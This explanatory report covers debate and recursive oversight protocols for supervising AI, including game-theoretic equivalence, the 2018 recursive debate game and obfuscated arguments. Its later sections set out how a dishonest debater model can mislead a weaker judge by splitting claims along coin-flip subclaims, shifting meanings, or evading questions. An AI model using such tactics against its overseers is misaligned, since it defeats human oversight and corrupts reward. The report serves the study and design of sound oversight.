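# Who controls the intermediate steps in debate and recursive oversight

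## What debate and recursive oversight ask of a judge, and which choices arise on the way

Debate and recursive oversight are methods for supervising AI systems whose work a person cannot check from end to end. In a debate, two AI models argue over whether an answer is right, and a judge who knows less than either of them decides which one wins. Recursive oversight is a looser label for procedures that break a large question into smaller ones, repeatedly if necessary, and use the smaller answers to answer the large question. The two overlap a good deal. Most debate protocols, the rules the participants follow, have been recursive since *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the idea. Iterated amplification, in which a human overseer builds the answer to a hard question from answers to easier ones, is also recursive but has no opponent.

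Debate and recursive oversight are needed because a model learns from the rewards its outputs earn, so somebody has to know which outputs deserve a reward. A person can judge a short answer by reading it, but longer outputs are harder. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that drafts legal contracts several thousand pages long. Expert lawyers would need a very long time to confirm that one such contract does what the client wanted, and their work would give the trainers a single labelled example. Reading a sample of pages isn't enough, at least for contracts, because a tiny error can matter. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) cites companies and governments that lost millions over misplaced commas. Other faults may not be visible in the output at all. In an example from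 *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), a model that runs a social-science study might compute hundreds of statistics on different subgroups and then write up the most surprising one, and the finished paper need not reveal this.

A judge in this position still has to give a reward, but he can see only whether the work looks right. Barnes and Christiano (2020) ran debates between people at the AI company OpenAI. In *Debate update*, they expect that most incentive schemes in this situation will favour the answer that sounds plausible to the supervisor over the one the model believes is best. Debate is meant to change what the judge has to look at.

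### A dispute over one library call

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from code review. One model writes a large pull request (a proposed set of changes to a shared codebase), and a second model reviews it for faults. The reviewer claims that a certain function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The coding model traces the function step by step on that input and argues that the value is correct. The reviewer then picks one step, a call to a function from an outside library, and claims that the library function does not behave as the coding model described. The coding model cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the production environment, where the code will actually run, has a different version of the library from the one documented.

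At that point the judge can look up the version number. He has not read the pull request and does not need to understand it.

But the judge looks up only one small fact, and the rules turn it into a verdict on the whole pull request. If the reviewer is right about the version, the step from "this call misbehaves" to "the pull request is faulty" is short. If the reviewer is wrong, the judge learns only that one objection failed, and he approves the code on the assumption that a reviewer with a better objection would have raised it. If the code is faulty but the reviewer points to a sound step of the trace, the judge will check that step correctly and still approve the code. So the verdict depends at least as much on the moves that led to the library call as on the judge's competence in checking it.

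### The terms

The coder in this example is the *prover*, the debater who makes and defends the opening claim, which might be "this pull request does what the team asked for and breaks nothing". The reviewer is the *challenger*, who disputes that claim. Papers often call the two debaters Alice and Bob, or A and B. The *judge* is the limited party whose decision settles the debate, and may be a person or a weaker model. Formal work calls the judge the verifier.

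A *subclaim* is a smaller claim that a debater offers in support of a larger one, and a *decomposition* is the splitting of a claim into subclaims. Subclaims can split again, which gives a tree with the opening claim at the root and questions small enough for the judge at the leaves. If every claim splits into $q$ subclaims and the splitting goes $d$ levels deep, the tree has $q^d$ leaves. Ten subclaims at each of four levels make 10,000 questions, which is too many to put to a human. A debate follows a single path down the tree, so in this example it takes four splits and the judge answers one question.

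Splitting a claim does not yet settle what follows from the pieces. For that the players need an *aggregation rule*, which gives the truth of a claim from the truth of its subclaims. "All must be true" suits the pull request, since one misbehaving function is enough to sink it. Li and colleagues illustrate "most must be true" with a research literature: a modelling assumption counts as justified if a majority of the published papers are correct and support it. They write the rule as $M_D(x, y, z)$, where $x$ is the claim, $y = (y_1, \ldots, y_q)$ are the subclaims and $z = (z_1, \ldots, z_q)$ are the answers to them, each 0 or 1. The rule may refuse a split altogether. If it accepts one, it has to satisfy

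$$M_D(x, y, z) = L(x) \quad \text{whenever } z_i = L(y_i) \text{ for every } i,$$

where $L$ gives the true answer to a question. In words, correct answers to the parts must yield the correct answer to the whole. This excludes a cheap trick. A prover could split "the pull request is correct" into "it compiles" and "it follows the style guide", answer both truthfully, and have shown next to nothing; a rule that accepted such a split would violate the condition as soon as the code had a bug. All parties agree on the aggregation rule before the debate starts, and Li and colleagues also require that human judgment can easily verify that it has this property.

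At the leaves, formal work replaces the person with a *human-judgment oracle*, usually written $\mathcal{O}$. A player asks it one small question and gets a yes or a no, which the theory treats as correct. In the 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the oracle also stands for other outside feedback, such as search results or sensor readings, and the version lookup would fit there too. Both the debaters and the judge may query the oracle. The debaters are allowed to because, in practice, a large model can already predict how a person would answer many small questions, so only the judge's queries take up a person's time. The oracle is still a considerable idealisation. The simplest version does not allow for a tired judge who misreads the version number, although the same paper also treats an oracle whose answers vary at random.

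Designers of protocols look for two guarantees, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues define them with two numbers, $c$ above one half and $s$ below it:

- *Completeness*: if the opening claim is true, an honest prover gets the judge to accept it with probability at least $c$, whatever the challenger does.
- *Soundness*: if the opening claim is false, an honest challenger holds the probability that the judge accepts it to at most $s$, whatever the prover does.

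A code-review protocol needs completeness to avoid rejecting good code and soundness to avoid merging bad code. Each guarantee assumes that one of the models is honest, so neither covers a debate in which both mislead the judge. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) argues that this assumption may be unrealistic, as may the assumption that the two models are equally capable.

People who analyse these protocols regularly use three notions from game theory. The first is a *zero-sum game*, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Debate is designed to be zero-sum. If the prover receives a payoff of $V$, the challenger receives $-V$, so no verdict can reward both.

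A *dominant strategy* is one that is best for a player whatever the opponent does. A reviewer who has one can follow it without knowing how the coder plays.

In some games, one player, the leader, commits to a strategy first, and the other, the follower, sees it and plays a best response. A *Stackelberg equilibrium* is the pair of strategies that results when the leader chooses the strategy with the best outcome for itself, given how the follower will respond.

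### The choices between the claim and the verdict

An *intermediate choice* is any decision that falls between the opening claim and the verdict. In the pull-request dispute there were five sorts of them to make:

- Who frames and splits the claim? The reviewer narrowed the matter to one function, and the coder's trace then cut that function into steps.
- Who answers the subclaims? The coder vouched for each step.
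- Who picks the subclaim to examine next? The reviewer pointed at the library call.
- Who can bind a player to an answer? Somebody has to hold the coder to its description of the library, or the coder can later claim to have meant something else.
- Who can stop? The argument carried on after the coder cited the documentation, and ended at the version number.

"Control" here means control over these choices. (The phrase "AI control" has another use in the field. Shah and colleagues apply it to monitoring, access limits and other measures that contain the harm from a model that acts against its developers' intentions.)

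The right to make one of these choices means little if another player can ignore it without penalty. *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes an example from free-text debates about a physics puzzle involving an iceberg in water. One debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same after melting if the density of the ice varied from place to place. The other did not want to answer, so he asked what "varying" meant and added a question of his own. The first debater was entitled to ask, but the format set no penalty for not answering, and judges in these debates found it hard to keep track of which questions were still open. The format lacked enforcement, meaning rules for what happens to a player who evades a choice or contradicts himself. Enforcement differs for each of the five choices.

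**Splitting.** Whoever splits the claim also frames the problem, and a debater can win with a bad frame without saying anything false. *Writeup* describes dishonest debaters who broke a problem down in the wrong way and then filled in the pieces with claims that were individually true. Under the rules of Li and colleagues, a debater loses immediately if the aggregation rule rejects the split. Barnes and Christiano add a question to every round about which answer is better given everything the debaters have said in that round, and a challenger who can find no false subclaim may use it to attack the split. Immediate loss is the cleaner penalty, but it requires a rule that can recognize a bad split, whereas the extra question relies on the challenger to find the flaw.

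**Answering.** Enforcement can be almost mechanical at this step. Li and colleagues apply the aggregation rule to the prover's answers and compare the result with the claim the prover is defending. If they differ, the prover loses immediately. For example, a coder who defends the whole pull request under "all must be true" but admits that one function is wrong loses without anyone having to read the code. The check only catches inconsistency, so a coder who falsely vouches for every function will pass it. The prover also doesn't have to be the one who answers. In the 2026 protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the challenger assigns probabilities to the prover's subclaims.

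**Picking.** The rules could let either debater pick the next point to debate, or choose between their proposals by lottery. Once a point is picked, the other side must not be able to escape it, so the rules in *Writeup* let the last round decide the whole debate. A coder who loses on the library call gets no credit for the rest of the pull request. The right to pick also needs a limit, because a dishonest debater can keep returning to the same question so that the debate never reaches anything small enough for the judge to assess. The remedy in Barnes and Christiano is to deduct a small part of a debater's score when it chooses the next branch.

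**Binding.** Suppose the coder has said that a function "checks its input". If the reviewer disputes this, the coder says it meant only that the function checks that the input is not empty, which is true. If the reviewer accepts the statement and disputes the conclusion instead, the coder says it meant a full check, from which the conclusion would follow. Asking the coder which it meant does not help much if it can see where the argument is heading and answer to suit. *Cross-examination* prevents this by putting the question to a separate copy of the debater, as it was when it made the statement, which knows nothing of what came later. If the answers conflict, the opponent quotes them, and *Writeup* instructs the judge that a debater should lose if there is compelling evidence that it lied or misled. This penalty therefore depends on the judge, the weakest party in the game, noticing that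 the two answers really conflict, whereas the consistency check on a prover's subclaims does not depend on the judge at all.

**Stopping.** If the reviewer was right and the production version did differ, the worst moment to end the pull-request dispute would have been just after the coder cited the documentation. A judge who was free to stop when he felt sure might well have stopped there and found for the wrong side. Protocols can instead fix a maximum depth or let the debaters decide when to stop. Under the charging scheme of Barnes and Christiano, the debate ends when neither debater will pay to continue. A debater may also want to stop to escape further scrutiny, in which case the rules have to penalize stopping. The rules in *Writeup* let a debater concede an objection or challenge it, as long as the depth limit allows another round. If the debaters concede every objection, the judge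 decides at once and is told to assume that he would more likely than not have accepted any of those objections after hearing both sides argue it.

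## Two games with the same possible outcomes and a different order of moves

Two protocols can give these choices to different players and still reach the same verdict whenever everybody plays perfectly. The logician Johan van Benthem, in *Extensive Games as Process Models* (2002), compares two tiny games that show how this can happen. The players are A and E, and the game ends at $p$, $q$ or $r$. (The letters only name the players. Neither is a prover or a challenger yet.)

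In the *A-first game*, A either ends the game at $p$ or passes the turn to E, who chooses between $q$ and $r$.

In the *E-first game*, E first decides whether $q$ or $r$ stays available. A then chooses between $p$ and the option E kept.

### Strategies and powers

A strategy specifies what a player does at every turn he might get. E has two strategies in either game, since she moves once and goes for $q$ or for $r$. A also has two in the A-first game. In the E-first game he has four, because he needs a reply to each of E's moves.

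| A's strategy | Outcome if E goes for $q$ | Outcome if E goes for $r$ | Available in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose $p$ regardless | $p$ | $p$ | both games |
| Accept whatever E chooses | $q$ | $r$ | both games |
| Accept $q$, but choose $p$ if E left $r$ | $q$ | $p$ | E-first game only |
| Accept $r$, but choose $p$ if E left $q$ | $p$ | $r$ | E-first game only |

A *power* is a set of outcomes within which a player can force the game to end, whatever the others do. In both games, the top two rows give A the powers $\{p\}$ and $\{q, r\}$, and the columns give E the powers $\{p, q\}$ and $\{p, r\}$.

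The bottom two rows list two additional powers for A in the E-first game, $\{p, q\}$ and $\{p, r\}$. Van Benthem treats these as weaker versions of the power $\{p\}$, because a player who can force $p$ can already guarantee that the game ends somewhere in $\{p, q\}$, and likewise in $\{p, r\}$. If we count powers this way, both players have the same powers in both games, although the order of moves is different.

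The two games come from the distributive law of propositional logic:

$$p \wedge (q \vee r) \;\leftrightarrow\; (p \wedge q) \vee (p \wedge r).$$

Logicians can turn a formula into a game in which E defends it and A attacks it. A chooses at every "and", because one false part makes the whole false, and E chooses at every "or", because one true part makes the whole true. E has a winning strategy exactly when the formula is true. The left side of the law produces the A-first game, and the right side produces the E-first game.

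The players' powers explain why the law holds. E wins if she can confine the game to true statements. Her powers are $\{p, q\}$ and $\{p, r\}$, so she can do this when $p$ and $q$ are both true or when $p$ and $r$ are both true, which is the condition on the right side of the law. A wins if he can confine the game to false statements. His powers let him do this when $p$ is false or when $q$ and $r$ are both false, which are the cases where the left side is false.

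In a zero-sum game, equal powers therefore guarantee that the same player wins both versions under perfect play. Van Benthem also proves that any finite two-player game in which both players see every move has the same powers as some two-move game, whichever player begins. Someone who looked only at powers could not tell a forty-round debate from one in which each side moves once.

The guarantee depends on the players being opponents. *A New Game Equivalence, its Logic and Algebra* (van Benthem, Bezhanishvili and Enqvist, 2018) presents the same pair of games with separate payoffs for each player. Outcome $p$ is worth 1 to A and 0 to E, $q$ is worth 0 to A and 3 to E, and $r$ is worth 2 to each. In the A-first game, A expects E to choose $q$, so he chooses $p$, which gives him 1 and E 0. In the E-first game, E knows that A would refuse $q$ but accept $r$, so she gives him the option of $r$,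 and they get 2 each. The results differ even though both players reason perfectly in both games. This difference can't arise in a zero-sum debate, at least as long as the debaters care only about winning.

### Two stricter standards of sameness

Requiring equal powers is a loose standard, because it ignores what a player leaves for the other to decide. Van Benthem and colleagues therefore propose comparing *basic powers*. A basic power is the exact set of outcomes that remain possible once one player has fixed a strategy and the other can do anything.

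Under this definition $\{p, q\}$ is no longer a weaker version of $\{p\}$. In the E-first game, A can rule out $r$ and let E decide whether the game ends at $p$ or $q$. He cannot do this in the A-first game, because he can only get $p$ by choosing it himself, and then E never moves. So A has the basic powers $\{p\}$ and $\{q, r\}$ in the A-first game, and $\{p\}$, $\{p, q\}$, $\{p, r\}$ and $\{q, r\}$ in the E-first game. E's basic powers are the same in both. The pair fails this standard only because A gains options by moving after E.

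The number of rounds matters here too. Van Benthem and colleagues describe a game in which A can end at $p$ or pass, E can then end at $q$ or pass back, and A finally picks $r$ or $s$. No two-move game in which the players see every move gives each player the same basic powers as this one does.

*Bisimulation* is a standard that compares two games step by step. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logics for Analyzing Games* (2019), it requires pairing the positions of the two games so that the same player moves in both, the same local facts hold in both, and every move in either game has a matching move in the other that leads to another such pair. Van Benthem's games fail this standard at the opening position, where A moves in one and E in the other.

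Relabelling the turns would not help, because the choices themselves differ. In the A-first game, A can bring E to a position where she decides between $q$ and $r$. In the E-first game, no such position exists for A to bring her to. Van Benthem writes this property as

$$\{\{A\}\}\big(\{\{E\}\}q \wedge \{\{E\}\}r\big),$$

where $\{\{A\}\}$ means that A can take the game to positions, final or intermediate, at which whatever follows is true. The formula holds at the start of the A-first game and not at the start of the E-first game. It is a formal way to say who can hand an intermediate choice to whom.

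So the pair has equal powers, unequal basic powers and no step-by-step equivalence. Bisimilar games always have equal powers, but van Benthem and colleagues found that they can have different basic powers, so bisimulation doesn't imply both of the other standards. The difference can arise when one game duplicates a position. If a game contains two copies of a position where E chooses between $p$ and $q$, she can plan to choose $p$ in one copy and $q$ in the other, which gives her the basic power $\{p, q\}$. With a single copy, she must choose one. The mismatch disappears if a strategy may leave several moves open instead of naming exactly one.

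*A New Game Equivalence and its Modal Logic* (van Benthem, Bezhanishvili and Enqvist, 2017), a conference version of the work, adds a standard based on the table of results for every combination of strategies. Games that match by this standard always have equal basic powers, and games with equal basic powers always have equal powers, but neither implication holds in reverse.

A full account of who can force which verdict in a debate still omits what else the transcript conveys to the judge. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) find in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a correct verdict does not determine this other information.

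### What happens when a player has to guess

The following example is this report's own. Suppose a pull request has a fault in one of two functions. A is now the coder, who wants approval, and E is the reviewer. At $p$ the judge decides from a summary, and A wins 40% of the time. At $q$ the judge checks one function, and at $r$ the other. A always wins if the judge checks the sound function and never wins if the judge checks the faulty one. Since the code is faulty, every win for A is a wrong verdict.

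If E knows which function is faulty, she sends the judge to it whenever she can. In both games, A's best reply is to choose the summary, and he wins 40% of the time. Equal powers describe perfect play of this kind.

Now suppose that E has to guess, while A knows where the fault is. In the A-first game, A compares 40% from the summary with 50% from letting E pick a function blindly, and he lets her pick. In the E-first game, E names the sound function half the time, and A accepts it and wins. The other half of the time she names the faulty one, and A retreats to the summary. His chance of winning is

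$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.4 = 0.7.$$

The games that gave identical results with a knowledgeable reviewer now let faulty code through 50% and 70% of the time.

In practice, a reviewer will often have some idea which function is faulty without being certain. If she picks the faulty function with probability $e$, and A knows $e$, he wins with probability $\max(0.4,\, 1-e)$ in the A-first game and $1 - 0.6e$ in the E-first game.

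| How often E picks the faulty function | A wins, A-first game | A wins, E-first game |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40% | 40% |
| 80% | 40% | 52% |
| 60% | 40% | 64% |
| 50% | 50% | 70% |

A reviewer who is right 80% of the time does as well as a perfect one in the A-first game, because A still prefers the summary to the risk of passing her the turn. In the E-first game, each of her mistakes leaves her worse off, because A sees it before he has to commit.

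A gets his 70% by accepting the sound function and otherwise choosing the summary. This strategy is one of the two rows of the strategy table treated as redundant in the count of powers. It is redundant against a perfect opponent, because it guarantees A no more than the summary does, but it is his best strategy against an opponent who guesses.

The gap also depends on what A knows. If he has no idea where the fault is either, he wins 50% of the time in both games. The same happens if he knows where the fault is but has to choose before he hears which function E has named. Van Benthem and colleagues show more generally that if A cannot see E's move in the E-first game, he has to respond the same way to either of her moves, and the basic powers of the two games agree again.

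This is consistent with the equality of powers in the original pair. Modelling a reviewer who has to guess requires adding an opening chance move that places the fault without her seeing where. Van Benthem uses another small game to show how much power a player can lose when she cannot see a move. A goes left or right, then E goes left or right, and E wins if she goes the opposite way from A. If E sees A's move, she can always win. Otherwise, she knows that one of her two moves wins but not which one, and neither player has a winning strategy. A challenger who knows that an argument contains an error but cannot locate it is in much the same position.

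A proof that two protocols give the same verdict under perfect play is little help in predicting how often each will be wrong with limited players. To predict this, one would need to know which player is likely to make mistakes and whether the opponent gets to move after seeing them. Van Benthem and colleagues acknowledge this limit, writing that two games may be the same for players who reason backwards from the end but not for players restricted to very simple strategies.

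Auction experiments suggest that the problem can remain even under a stricter standard. In a second-price sealed-bid auction, everybody submits one bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. In an ascending clock auction, the price rises until only one bidder remains. Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, points out that choosing when to quit is the same as choosing a bid, so the two formats are strategically equivalent. If a bidder knows what the object is worth to him, his dominant strategy in both is to go up to that value and no further. Yet laboratory subjects are substantially more likely to follow this strategy in the clock auction.

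The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because bidders in an ordinary clock auction can also see their rivals drop out. Seeing this should not matter to a bidder who is sure of his own value, but it may still affect how people behave and could explain some of the difference.

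## The challenger picks the subclaim: recursive debate as first proposed

A reviewer who has to guess where a fault lies does badly if the coder can respond to her guess. In the earliest debate protocol, the challenger has to make such a choice at every level of the tree. Irving and colleagues proved in 2018 that this protocol can settle a huge class of questions if the challenger chooses correctly every time.

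### The 2018 game

In the simplest form of debate, two models see a question and each states an answer. The rules don't assign sides, so both may give the same answer. The models then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which one gave the most true, useful information.

Irving and colleagues use the question of where to go on vacation as an example. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge can't end the debate when he feels sure. It continues until one side resigns because it doubts that another statement could change his mind.

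Each statement answers the one before instead of listing the merits of the two places, and a debater who changes course ("Wait, no... Hawaii!") loses. Debates stay short because a debater needs to refute only one of the opponent's points, whereas competitive debaters lose marks for every argument they leave unanswered. The approach depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others.

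They also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the image and took turns revealing pixels to a judge, a neural network that saw nothing else. One program argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. The judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time from six random pixels. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of games if the liar had to name its digit at the start, but only 74.4% if any wrong digit counted as a win for the liar. Under the second rule, the honest program won 81.5% of games when it moved second and 67.4% when it moved first. Both programs searched thousands of continuations before each move, with full access to the judge. The experiment therefore approximates perfect play, and we can't infer much from it about debaters who can't find the best moves.

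### Splitting and picking

The recursive form gives the two debaters different jobs:

1. The prover splits her claim into subclaims and answers each of them.
2. The judge checks that these answers, taken together, would support the claim.
3. The challenger picks one subclaim whose answer he disputes.
4. That subclaim becomes the new claim, and the debaters repeat the steps until the judge can check what is left.

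Irving and colleagues illustrate this with counting primes. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. She has to say how many lie in each half of the range, and Bob picks the half where her count is wrong.

| Range in dispute | Alice's split | True counts | Bob picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–99 | 15 in 0–49, 11 in 50–99 | 15 and 10 | 50–99 |
| 50–99 | 6 in 50–74, 5 in 75–99 | 6 and 4 | 75–99 |
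| 75–99 | 2 in 75–87, 3 in 88–99 | 2 and 2 | 88–99 |
| 88–99 | 2 in 88–93, 1 in 94–99 | 1 and 1 | 88–93 |
| 88–93 | 1 in 88–90, 1 in 91–93 | 1 and 0 | 91–93 |
| 91–93 | 1 in 91, 0 in 92–93 | 0 and 0 | 91 |

After six picks, the judge only has to decide whether 91 is prime. It is 7 × 13, so Alice loses. At each step, the judge also checks that Alice's two counts add up to the count she is defending. If they do and her total is false, at least one of the halves must be false too, so Bob can always pick a false one. If Alice's total is true and she stays honest, Bob has no false count to pick.

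There are $2^n$ numbers of up to $n$ binary digits, but a debate about how many of them are prime needs only about $n$ picks. However, Bob has to know the true counts in the third column of the table, and the best method that Irving and colleagues cite for counting these primes takes roughly $2^{n/2}$ steps.

### What unlimited debaters can settle

*PSPACE* is the class of problems that a computer can solve, given unlimited time, using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Counting primes is in PSPACE because a computer can go through the numbers one at a time and store only the current number and the running total. Other examples are working out perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves, and running a deterministic simulation for exponentially many steps when a description of its state stays small.

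Irving and colleagues prove that debate with perfect play can answer any question in PSPACE. They replace the human with an algorithm $H$ that runs in polynomial time (the number of steps, again, grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length) and accepts or rejects at the end of the debate. For a question $q$, Alice can win if

$$\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \cdots H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots) = 1.$$

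In words, Alice has an opening statement $x_0$ such that, for every reply $x_1$ by Bob, she has a further statement $x_2$, and so on until $H$ accepts. This is a longer version of the logic games that van Benthem used for the distributive law, with "there exists" as a long "or" and "for every" as a long "and". By a standard theorem of complexity theory, every PSPACE problem has this form, with a number of turns polynomial in the length of the question. If the formula is true, Alice has a winning strategy, and otherwise Bob has one.

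Each turn greatly expands the set of questions the judge can settle. Alone, he can answer only the questions that $H$ can work out for itself. If Alice may make one statement, he can also settle questions in NP, where someone else finds the solution and he checks it. With a reply from Bob, he can go one step further. The limit is PSPACE, which he reaches when the number of turns can grow with the size of the question.

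But the proof only establishes that the right move exists at every turn. Finding it may take a debater far more computation than any real model has. This was the main objection Brown-Cohen and colleagues raised in 2023, when they argued that the honest debater may have to simulate exponentially many steps. Irving and colleagues present the theorem as an analogy and don't expect trained models to solve all of PSPACE. They did see that unequal debaters would be a problem, since if Alice is much stronger than Bob, she may tell lies that he can't refute. They proposed using the same network for both debaters to address this.

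Even an all-knowing Bob may have no wrong step to pick when the question is about a simulation with random noise at every step. Alice can choose the noise so that each step is plausible but the final result is extremely improbable. Irving and colleagues note that specifying the random numbers in advance, as part of the question, restores the theorem, but they doubt that real models could learn to play the resulting game.

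### A challenger who knows that there is an error, but not where

Suppose Alice claims that 8,051 is prime, which is false because it equals 83 × 97. Any composite number has a factor between 2 and its square root, which here is a little under 90, so she can defend her claim by saying that 8,051 has no factor from 2 to 89. She splits this into two subclaims, "no factor from 2 to 45" and "no factor from 46 to 89", and both must be true for her to win.

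If Bob knows that 83 is a factor, he picks 46–89. Alice keeps splitting the range he picks, and he chooses 68–89, 79–89, 79–84, 82–84, 83–84 and, on his seventh pick, 83. The judge divides 8,051 by 83, gets exactly 97, and rules against Alice.

Suppose Bob knows only that 8,051 is composite. He can find this out without seeing a factor. If $p$ is an odd prime, dividing $2^{p-1}$ by $p$ always leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing $2^{8050}$ by 8,051 leaves 2,274, which Bob can calculate quickly by repeated squaring. So he is certain that one of Alice's two subclaims is false, but he can't tell from the remainder which one.

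If Bob picks 2–45, he has already lost, because 8,051 has no factor in that range. Alice can then truthfully defend everything that follows, and the judge may end up confirming that 31 does not divide 8,051. If Bob is equally likely to end at any of the 88 numbers from 2 to 89, he reaches 83 in one debate out of 88. Alice's false claim therefore survives about 99% of the time, even though this Bob has the same right to choose as the first one.

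He could still save himself here by trying all 88 numbers before the debate, or by noticing that 8,051 is $90^2 - 7^2$, which gives (90 − 7)(90 + 7). Neither method works for RSA-2048, the example in Barnes and Christiano, which is a 617-digit product of two secret primes. Its square root is close to $2^{1024}$, so the same halving argument takes about 1,024 picks. That would make a long conversation, but a computer could get through it quickly. A primality test quickly shows that the number is composite. Brown-Cohen and colleagues name the Miller–Rabin test, a more reliable relative of the remainder calculation above. But there is no known efficient way to find the factors, and if Bob could pick the right half every time, he would have found one by the end of the debate. Picking correctly is therefore at least as hard as factoring the number.

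Alice's task is easier. Each round she writes down a midpoint and denies that there is a factor on either side, which she can do without knowing the factors. This is an *obfuscated argument*: both debaters know it contains an error, but neither can feasibly locate it. It reverses the central claim of the 2018 proposal, because here lying takes almost no effort and refuting the lie is intractable. Giving both debaters the same network doesn't help because, as Li and colleagues point out, the failure arises between equally powerful debaters, as long as their power is limited.

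Obfuscation also removes the savings that recursion was meant to bring. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post, works through a debate with two levels. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps that the models understand, and each expands into 1,000 steps that a person could check. The prover has to write out only 2,000 steps if the challenger can point to the bad step. If the challenger can't, all 1,000 steps have to be expanded, which takes a million steps.

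### Why the judge can't give either side the benefit of the doubt

Bob could simply tell the judge that he is sure there is an error and can't say where. Should the judge believe him?

The number 8,053 is prime, and its square root is also a little under 90, so an honest Alice can defend its primality with the same argument, split at the same points. A dishonest Bob can then make the same complaint, that one of the subclaims must be false although he can't tell which. If the judge accepts such complaints, he rejects a true claim about 8,053, and the protocol loses completeness because any challenger can defeat any long argument just by complaining. If he dismisses them, he accepts the false claim about 8,051, and the protocol loses soundness.

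Spot checks barely help him. If he tests one number at random from 2 to 89, the result supports Alice every time in the debate about 8,053 and 87 times out of 88 in the debate about 8,051. He would have to test nearly all 88 numbers to tell the two cases apart reliably.

Barnes and Christiano don't believe that RSA-2048 itself would defeat a debate. The honest debater could show the judge a proof that the primality test works. He might also persuade the judge that mistakes in such a proof are much easier to find than factors are, so that failing to find a mistake is some evidence that the proof is correct, while failing to find factors is very little evidence that a number is prime. The difficulty is serious when no such explanation is available. An honest debater may not know whether a flaw in his own argument would be easy to find. Or he may know it from experience with hundreds of similar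 problems, which he can't pass on to the judge in a debate.

### The same problem in debates between people

The worry was a few years old by 2020. Barnes and Christiano added the finding that people could produce obfuscated arguments in ordinary language. Debaters at OpenAI argued over physics problems too hard for the judge. As far as the researchers could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every problem they had been studying, including the iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string.

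A debater can defend an assigned answer, right or wrong, by finding a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The subclaim should sound like something an honest debater would say, and it should be substantial enough to support the answer if assumed. The debater argues that the subclaim is true and that the answer follows from it, then defends both of these statements in the same way. Eventually, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to prove nearly anything.

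Barnes and Christiano also give a version in formal logic, which shows why the challenger gets nowhere. To defend a false claim $F$, choose a statement $A$ that is true with probability one half and assert two things:

- $A$
- $A \Rightarrow F$ (if $A$, then $F$)

If $A$ is false, the first assertion is wrong, and the second is true because an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true in logic. If $A$ is true, the first assertion is right and the second is wrong. So exactly one of them is false, and a challenger who can't tell whether $A$ is true can't tell which one. The prover can defend each assertion with a fresh coin-flip statement. After two rounds there are four assertions, and after twenty there are about a million. In either case only one is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one.

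The recipe works because the prover chooses how to split the claim. She only has to split it along questions that neither she nor the challenger can answer, which doesn't require her to know more than the challenger.

The physics debates show that people can build dishonest arguments of this kind quite readily, but not how often a good challenger would fail against one. The honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano wrote out for comparison were also long. Some had about 30 steps with less than half of the tree filled in, and a judge often had to be at least 99% confident in a single step to side with the honest debater, which they thought was probably too much to ask. This supports their view that length and complexity don't reveal that an argument is dishonest. But they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws in the dishonest arguments, and they found the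 tactic's benefit less clear in free-text debates, where a dishonest debater has plenty of cruder tricks.

### The first remedies

Obfuscated arguments differ from the reasoning that led the debater to the answer, but many honest arguments do too, so this difference is not the kind of recognizable feature that people had hoped to find. An expert who solved a physics problem with a shortcut, for example, has to justify the shortcut to a layman or argue without it, and either way the argument no longer resembles his original reasoning.

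The 2020 rules already let Bob state conditional probabilities. In the debate about 8,051, he can say that there is a 50% chance that the lower half contains no factors, and that if it contains none, there is a 0% chance that the upper half contains none either. These probabilities express exactly what he knows, but the debate still has to continue in one of the two halves, and he still can't say which.

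A reader suggested that the honest debater should open a second debate about whether the argument is obfuscated. The reply was that the debater's reasons for thinking so may be little more than a feeling that one approach to a problem gets messy and another stays clean. Debate is poorly suited to knowledge that comes from seeing patterns in many examples. Barnes hoped to cover such knowledge with *imitative generalization*, a method for checking what a model has learned from data. She discussed it as an addition to debate in an interview with Filan (2021).

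*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explores a trick for exposing a prover who claims to know more than she does. Bob multiplies two primes he has chosen, at least one of which lies in a certain range, and asks a copy of Alice that has not seen the debate whether the product has a factor in that range. (Cross-examination uses copies in a similar way.) If the copy says no, as Alice did about the original number, Bob can prove it wrong. If it says it doesn't know, he has to go back to picking among Alice's original subclaims.

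The trick requires Bob to make up problems that look just like the real one and whose answers he knows, which isn't always possible. The post's counterexample uses a cryptographic hash function, where nobody can feasibly work backwards from the output to an input. Suppose the problem is to find a string that, combined with a given one, hashes to a fixed value. Bob can't prepare an instance with a known answer, because he would have to solve it first. If the target value is instead part of the problem, he can choose both strings and compute the target from them. Another objection, raised in the comments, is that a dishonest Alice could answer "I don't know" every time. To hold this against her, Bob would need to show that his problem is about as hard as hers, and the researchers had no workable way to formalize that.

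The surest remedy is to have both debaters write out their entire arguments so that a model trained to imitate a human checker can go through every step. This works only for arguments short enough to write down. Barnes and Christiano concluded that when debaters have limited power, the class of problems debate can settle shrinks from PSPACE to *MA*, the problems for which a judge using some random choices can check a complete written argument of manageable length in a manageable time.

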